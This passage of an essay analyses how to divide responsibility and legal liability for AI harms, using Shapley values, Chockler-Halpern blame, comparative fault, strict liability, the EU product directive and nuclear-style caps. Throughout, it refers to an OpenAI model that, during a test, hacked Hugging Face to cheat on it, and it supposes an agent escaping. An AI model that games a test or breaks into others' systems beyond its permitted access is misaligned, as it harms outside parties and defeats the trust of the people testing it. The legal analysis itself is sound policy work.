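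One way to divide the responsibility is the Shapley value, a concept from economics. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that it was originally meant to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who created it. To apply it here, we can imagine that the parties decide to act one at a time, in a random order. In each order, the party whose decision completes a way to prevent the disaster gets the credit. A party's share of the responsibility is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the credit.

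Four parties can line up in 24 orders. Developer A gets the credit in 6 of them, or 1/4. In two of these it comes second, right after B, and in the other four it comes third, after B and either the government or the public. A gets no credit if the government and the public have both gone before it, because they have already prevented the disaster. The same count applies to the other three parties, so each has a share of 1/4.

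In version two, the government and the public can't respond to the danger until at least one developer discloses it. In this version, a developer that acts both holds back and discloses what it knows.

| Party | When it completes prevention | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | After B alone (2), B and the government (2), B and the public (2), or the government and the public (2) | 8 of 24 | 1/3 |
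| Developer B | The same, with A in place of B | 8 of 24 | 1/3 |
| Government | After the public and A (2), or the public and B (2) | 4 of 24 | 1/6 |
| The public | After the government and A (2), or the government and B (2) | 4 of 24 | 1/6 |

The developers' combined share rises from a half to two thirds only because the other parties now depend on them for information. This is a reason to establish what each party knew before dividing responsibility.

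The Shapley value is limited as a guide to blame because it depends on what each party could have done and ignores what each one did. If A had held back in version one while B carried on, A's share would still be 1/4. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) separates forward responsibility, which covers every way events could go, from backward responsibility, which concerns the way they went. The calculation above measures forward responsibility.

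The shares also depend on how many parties the judge counts. If three voters who decide by majority replace the public in version one, each voter's share is 1/10. Together they have 3/10, more than the public's 1/4, and the other parties' shares fall to 7/30 each, although nobody's conduct has changed.

### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern proposed another measure, which starts from what happened. They find the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for a party's own conduct to decide the outcome. If that number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1).

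In version one, with nobody acting, A's conduct would have been decisive if B had held back. That is one change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The government needed only the public's backing, so its degree is also 1/2, as are B's and the public's. In version two, the government needed both the public's backing and a developer's disclosure. Those are two changes, so its degree is 1/3.

| | Shapley value, version one | Degree, version one | Shapley value, version two | Degree, version two |
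|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Government | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| The public | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Total for all four | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5/3 |

The degrees don't have to add up to 1 because each one measures how close a single party came to deciding the outcome, and several parties can be equally close. If any one of the four could have prevented the disaster alone, each would have a degree of 1. If preventing it had required all four to act, each would have a degree of 1/4. The Shapley value is 1/4 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether each party could have prevented the disaster alone.

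But the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest combination that achieves prevention, so the developers stay at 1/2 in version two, even though the government and the public now need one of them as well. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) objects that measures of this kind rank something that matters in one small combination above something that matters in hundreds of slightly larger ones.

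Chockler and Halpern's measure seems to match how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group whose task was to count triangles. The measure predicted their answers better than a test of whether each member alone had made the difference. Jurors may reason in a similar way, although counting triangles is very different from regulating AI.

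### What happens to one voter

Chockler and Halpern introduce their measure of responsibility with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. At 1001–0 it is 1/501. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1.

A voter's degree of responsibility therefore depends more on the margin than on the size of the electorate. If 60 million people vote against inspecting AI laboratories and 40 million vote for it, about 10 million other opponents would have to switch before one opponent's vote decided the result, so her degree is about one in 10 million. If the measure had failed by a single vote in version one, her degree would be 1/2, because only the government's failure to act would have to change before her vote decided the outcome. Splitting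 the public's Shapley share of 1/4 equally among 100 million voters gives each of them one part in 400 million, whatever the margin.

Either way, one person's figure is normally too small to justify blaming her. But it doesn't cancel her duty to act with others, which depends on considerations such as Young's criteria of power and collective ability.

### From responsibility to blame

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a party believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not which one. The marksman who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

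In version two, a developer that had seen its own test results might have put the chance of disaster at 60%, while the government reasonably put it at 10%. If each expected nobody else to act, the developer's blame is 0.6 × 1/2, or 0.3, and the government's is 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.03. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what someone should have believed. If the government ignored briefings that would have raised its estimate to 60%, its blame by that standard rises to 0.2.

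They warn that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. The numbers also don't show whose job it was to act. A judge can use them to check whether a division of blame is plausible, for example by asking why the public gets as much blame as a developer that withheld its results. The numbers shouldn't replace evidence about duties and conduct.

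### Who pays when someone can't

Under comparative fault, an American jury weighs each party's conduct and assigns each a share of the fault, totalling 100%. The victim's own share reduces her compensation. In California, a user who was 60% at fault can still recover 40% of her loss, but in many other states she would get nothing because most of the fault was hers. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out that California's ban on the "autonomous AI" defence keeps comparative fault, so a developer can still argue that a user or another company shares the blame.

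When one party at fault can't pay, the liability rule determines who bears its share. Suppose an AI agent causes a user a loss of $100 million, and a jury finds the developer 60% at fault, the company that deployed the agent 30% and the user 10%, but the deployer is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, each company is liable for $90 million, so the user can collect it all from the developer, which can then try to recover $30 million from the deployer. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the user can collect $60 million from the developer and loses whatever the deployer can't pay. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act of 1977, a model law for American states, divides the deployer's unpaid share between the developer and the user.

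| Rule | User recovers | Who bears the deployer's $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $90 million | The developer |
| Several liability | $60 million | The user |
| Reallocation | $85.7 million | The developer ($25.7 million) and the user ($4.3 million) |

California combines the first two rules in negligence cases. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as lost wages, but only severally liable for noneconomic losses, such as pain. If $60 million of the user's loss were economic, the developer would owe her $54 million (90% of that) plus $24 million (60% of the remaining $40 million), for a total of $78 million.

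Joint liability is fairer to the user in this example, because the developer chose to do business with the deployer and could have required it to carry insurance. It is harder to defend when the solvent party did little wrong. If the developer were 5% at fault and the deployer 85%, the developer would still have to pay $90 million. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) suggests a regime that might make a model's host and its user jointly liable for harm to others. This would protect strangers well, but an ordinary subscriber could be sued for an entire loss that she had little power to prevent.

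### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi wanted accident law to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. He would therefore assign a loss to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent such accidents at the lowest cost, whether or not that party was at fault.

If a flaw in an agent has a 1% chance of causing the $100 million loss, the expected cost is $1 million. Suppose the developer could fix the flaw for $200,000, the deployer could filter the agent's actions for $500,000, and users could check its work for a total of $3 million.

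| Who is liable | What that party does | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fixes the flaw | $200,000 |
| Deployer | Adds a filter | $500,000 |
| Users | Nothing, because checking costs more than the expected loss | $1 million |

If the deployer were liable, it might pay the developer to fix the flaw, and both could be better off. Strangers can't make such bargains. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract with OpenAI about how OpenAI tested its models and didn't know the test was happening.

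The Hand formula requires a judge to compare costs and risks after an accident. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff argued in 1972 that a judge can often skip that step and ask who was in the best position to make the comparison beforehand. That party then pays for the accidents it decides not to prevent. This approach is useful for AI because a court doesn't have to know the right level of containment to see that OpenAI was better placed than Hugging Face to choose it. It works less well when several parties must act to prevent an accident, as in version two, because making one pay gives the others less reason to do their part.

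### Strict liability for AI

Calabresi's reasoning often leads to strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants to extend strict liability to frontier AI. Weil notes that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, OpenAI would have been liable. Because AI agents are not legal persons, Hugging Face would instead have to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent. It would need to show what reasonable care in testing a frontier model looks like, using evidence that OpenAI holds.

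A negligence claim now looks stronger than Weil suggested in July, because METR and OpenAI have since published their findings about the May and June warnings. But the next company may have had no warnings. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, thinks negligence would be hard to prove if a model behaved harmfully for the first time, which could leave "victims without perpetrators".

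Strict liability also affects how often a company does something dangerous. Suppose a test run is worth $60,000 to a developer but creates $100,000 of expected harm to outsiders, even with every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, the developer owes nothing if it was careful, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $100,000, so it cancels the run.

By October 2026 the general idea that AI companies should pay for harm had unusually broad support. The Indian Express lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, among the supporters. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. Not all of these people support strict liability,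 and a company can accept liability for negligence while expecting to win most cases. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic still regarded liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

### The objections of October 2026

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists three drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and could push AI companies into their customers' markets.

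Strict liability could fail because a victim still has to show who caused the harm. Weil reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack without identifying the model behind it, and learned which model it was only when OpenAI announced it. Strict liability also gives companies more to lose by confessing, so it needs to be combined with a legal duty to report incidents.

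The objection about open source is serious, because a developer that publishes a model can't supervise what others do with it or take it back. Few developers would publish if they had to pay for every later misuse. Legislators could limit strict liability to a company's own tests and commercial services. But that would leave a gap if open models become as dangerous as closed ones. Altman told a podcast in October that powerful open-source models would bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems". He has a commercial interest in that view, since those models compete with his company's.

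A company that has to pay for its customers' accidents may also prefer to run their services itself so that it can monitor the model. This could make the services safer but leave customers with less choice. Developers could reduce the problem by contractually requiring customers to take precautions and carry insurance, although, as with the insolvent deployer, such a contract protects the developer only to the extent that the customer can pay.

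An older objection is that liability slows innovation. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, observes that COVID-19 vaccines, rocket launches and the internet all benefited from limits on liability. But regulators had to authorise the vaccines, and they license commercial launches. Frontier AI companies had no comparable approval to offer in exchange for protection from lawsuits. *Product liability*, a New York Times editorial reprinted by DT Next, cites the law professor Bryan Choi's point that early aviation grew into a large industry even though lawmakers imposed strict liability on it.

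### Harms too large to compensate

Liability can deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. In an essay for Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or ten million.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging companies for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. The following example uses invented numbers to show how that could work.

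1. A test has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 billion.
2. The developer is worth $500 billion and can't lose more than that. Its expected payment is one ten-thousandth of $500 billion, or $50 million, which leaves $950 million of the risk uncovered.
3. The same test has a one in 100 chance of a smaller accident, in which an agent escapes and does $20 million of damage.
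4. If the smaller accident happens, the court adds punitive damages of $950 million ÷ 0.01, or $95 billion. The developer now expects to pay for the whole risk, and has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

American courts could hardly award such a sum under present law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 4,750 times the $20 million of damage. The developer couldn't insure against it either. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that a policy from the reinsurer Munich Re for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million. Weil's framework would also require companies to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according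 to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk on it, but they can't do that if no insurer sells the cover.

An even bigger problem is that a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a tenfold error would change the award roughly tenfold. Companies might also work on preventing embarrassing small accidents and neglect the large risk. Weil concedes this in a discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He would set higher damages for the small accidents whose prevention would most reduce the large risk. That is sensible, but it requires the court to estimate another uncertain quantity.

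Weil accepts in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability deals poorly with catastrophes unlikely to be preceded by a smaller accident, and that it can't make a leading company pay for speeding up its rivals. Even so, Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* against three other scholars who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until there is proper regulation. The other scholars have the better argument about the largest harms, because a regulator can require a safeguard before anyone is hurt. Weil's position is stronger for ordinary accidents like the breach of Hugging Face, since a lawsuit doesn't depend on officials who may be unwilling to act.

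### The European directives

European law already has a form of strict liability for products, and a new Product Liability Directive extends it to AI. The directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove fault. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that judges assessing a defect will consider a product's ability to keep learning, and that the directive removes financial caps and the €500 threshold for property claims.

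This is more generous than American product law in one respect. Hyperdimensional points out that since 1998 the American Law Institute's guidance has judged a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. That makes a design defect claim resemble a negligence claim.

The directive compensates only people, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Harm from a defective AI product | Does the directive cover it? |
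|---|---|
| A user's death, or a medically certified psychological injury | Yes |
| Private files destroyed, with no free way to restore them | Yes, unless the owner also used them for work |
| Money an agent loses through a bad trade | No, because it is purely economic loss |
| A leak of private medical information | Not by itself, though data protection law may apply |
| Damage to a company's servers | No, because companies can't claim |

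A European family in the Raines' position could therefore bring a claim, although a developer might reply that the directive covers only software, not the information it produces. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive even if its rules had already applied in July, and the research model that did most of the damage was not on the market. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) ("AI agents") similarly explains that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money.

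The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds this software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. American legislators could copy this rule to answer part of Kahn's second objection. Several companies can also be jointly and severally liable for the same damage, according to *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, so victims are better protected if one company fails.

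Member states have been slow to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that by June only Hungary had done so and ten others had published drafts, some of which interpreted the directive differently. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial update may bring them under the new ones. AI companies update their models often, so the date a victim used a chatbot could affect her claim.

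A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with some of the remaining cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people and businesses sue for negligence, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), which leaves such claims largely to national law.

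Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the old directive in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly covers how companies should prevent harm and does little to compensate a business that an AI agent has hacked. Van Sparrentak's proposal would suit the incidents of 2026 better than the old directive alone, because most of those incidents happened during tests.

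### How a cap leaves the largest losses with the public

The Hindustan Times article reports that some officials in the AI and insurance industries want the American government to provide a backstop for AI liability. The nuclear industry has had one since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because insurers would not cover the worst accidents and companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability.

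Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors contribute, up to a little over $150 million for each reactor. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is the most the industry can be made to pay. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims but hasn't committed any particular sum.

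| Cost of an accident | Industry and insurers pay | Left to victims and taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $16 billion | $34 billion (68%) |
| $200 billion | $16 billion | $184 billion (92%) |

A cap protects the public well against moderate accidents. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, and people living nearby did not have to wait for a bankrupt utility to pay. Sharing the second layer also gives each owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety, which supports the peer pressure that Rees described at INPO.

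A cap, though, weakens the industry's incentive to prevent the largest accidents. A precaution that lowers the probability of a $200 billion accident by one in a thousand is worth $200 million to society. With liability capped at $16 billion, the industry saves only $16 million, so it would not spend $50 million on the precaution unless a regulator required it. A similar backstop for AI would be hard to justify without inspections at least as strict as those for reactors.

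Removing the cap would not be enough either. Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant could not pay for the 2011 disaster, so the state advanced the money and took control of the company. By 2016 the official estimate of the total cost had reached ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. The public effectively insures any company that could cause more damage than it is worth, even if no law requires it to.

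### Why nobody can sue the public

The public can therefore bear a large share of a loss, but no court can order it to pay that share. An electorate is not a legal person, voting for a careless government breaks no law, and the ballot is secret. Even if the Shapley value gives the public a 1/6 share in version two, a judge would have no defendant to hold liable for it.

Suing the government over inadequate regulation is difficult. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the United States for about $4 billion because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not passed on a warning from an earlier incident at a plant in Ohio. In 1984 a federal appeals court rejected the claim. American law generally protects the government from lawsuits over decisions that involve policy judgement, including many about how to regulate. An agency that chose not to inspect AI laboratories would probably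 have the same protection.

If the claim had succeeded, taxpayers would have paid it, including people who lived near the plant and had opposed nuclear power. That is still fairer than leaving the whole loss with the victims, because it spreads the cost. In version two, with $12 billion of damage, the Shapley shares would be $4 billion for each developer and $2 billion each for the government and the public. Taxpayers would have to pay both the government's and the public's shares, $4 billion in all, since a government has little money of its own. Without a law requiring taxpayers to pay, victims would bear that $4 billion themselves unless the developers were jointly liable for it.

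Legislators can decide in advance how much of a future loss the public will bear. They could require each developer to pay into a compensation fund as its models become more dangerous, and let victims claim from it without proving fault. The public would then pay only after the fund ran out.
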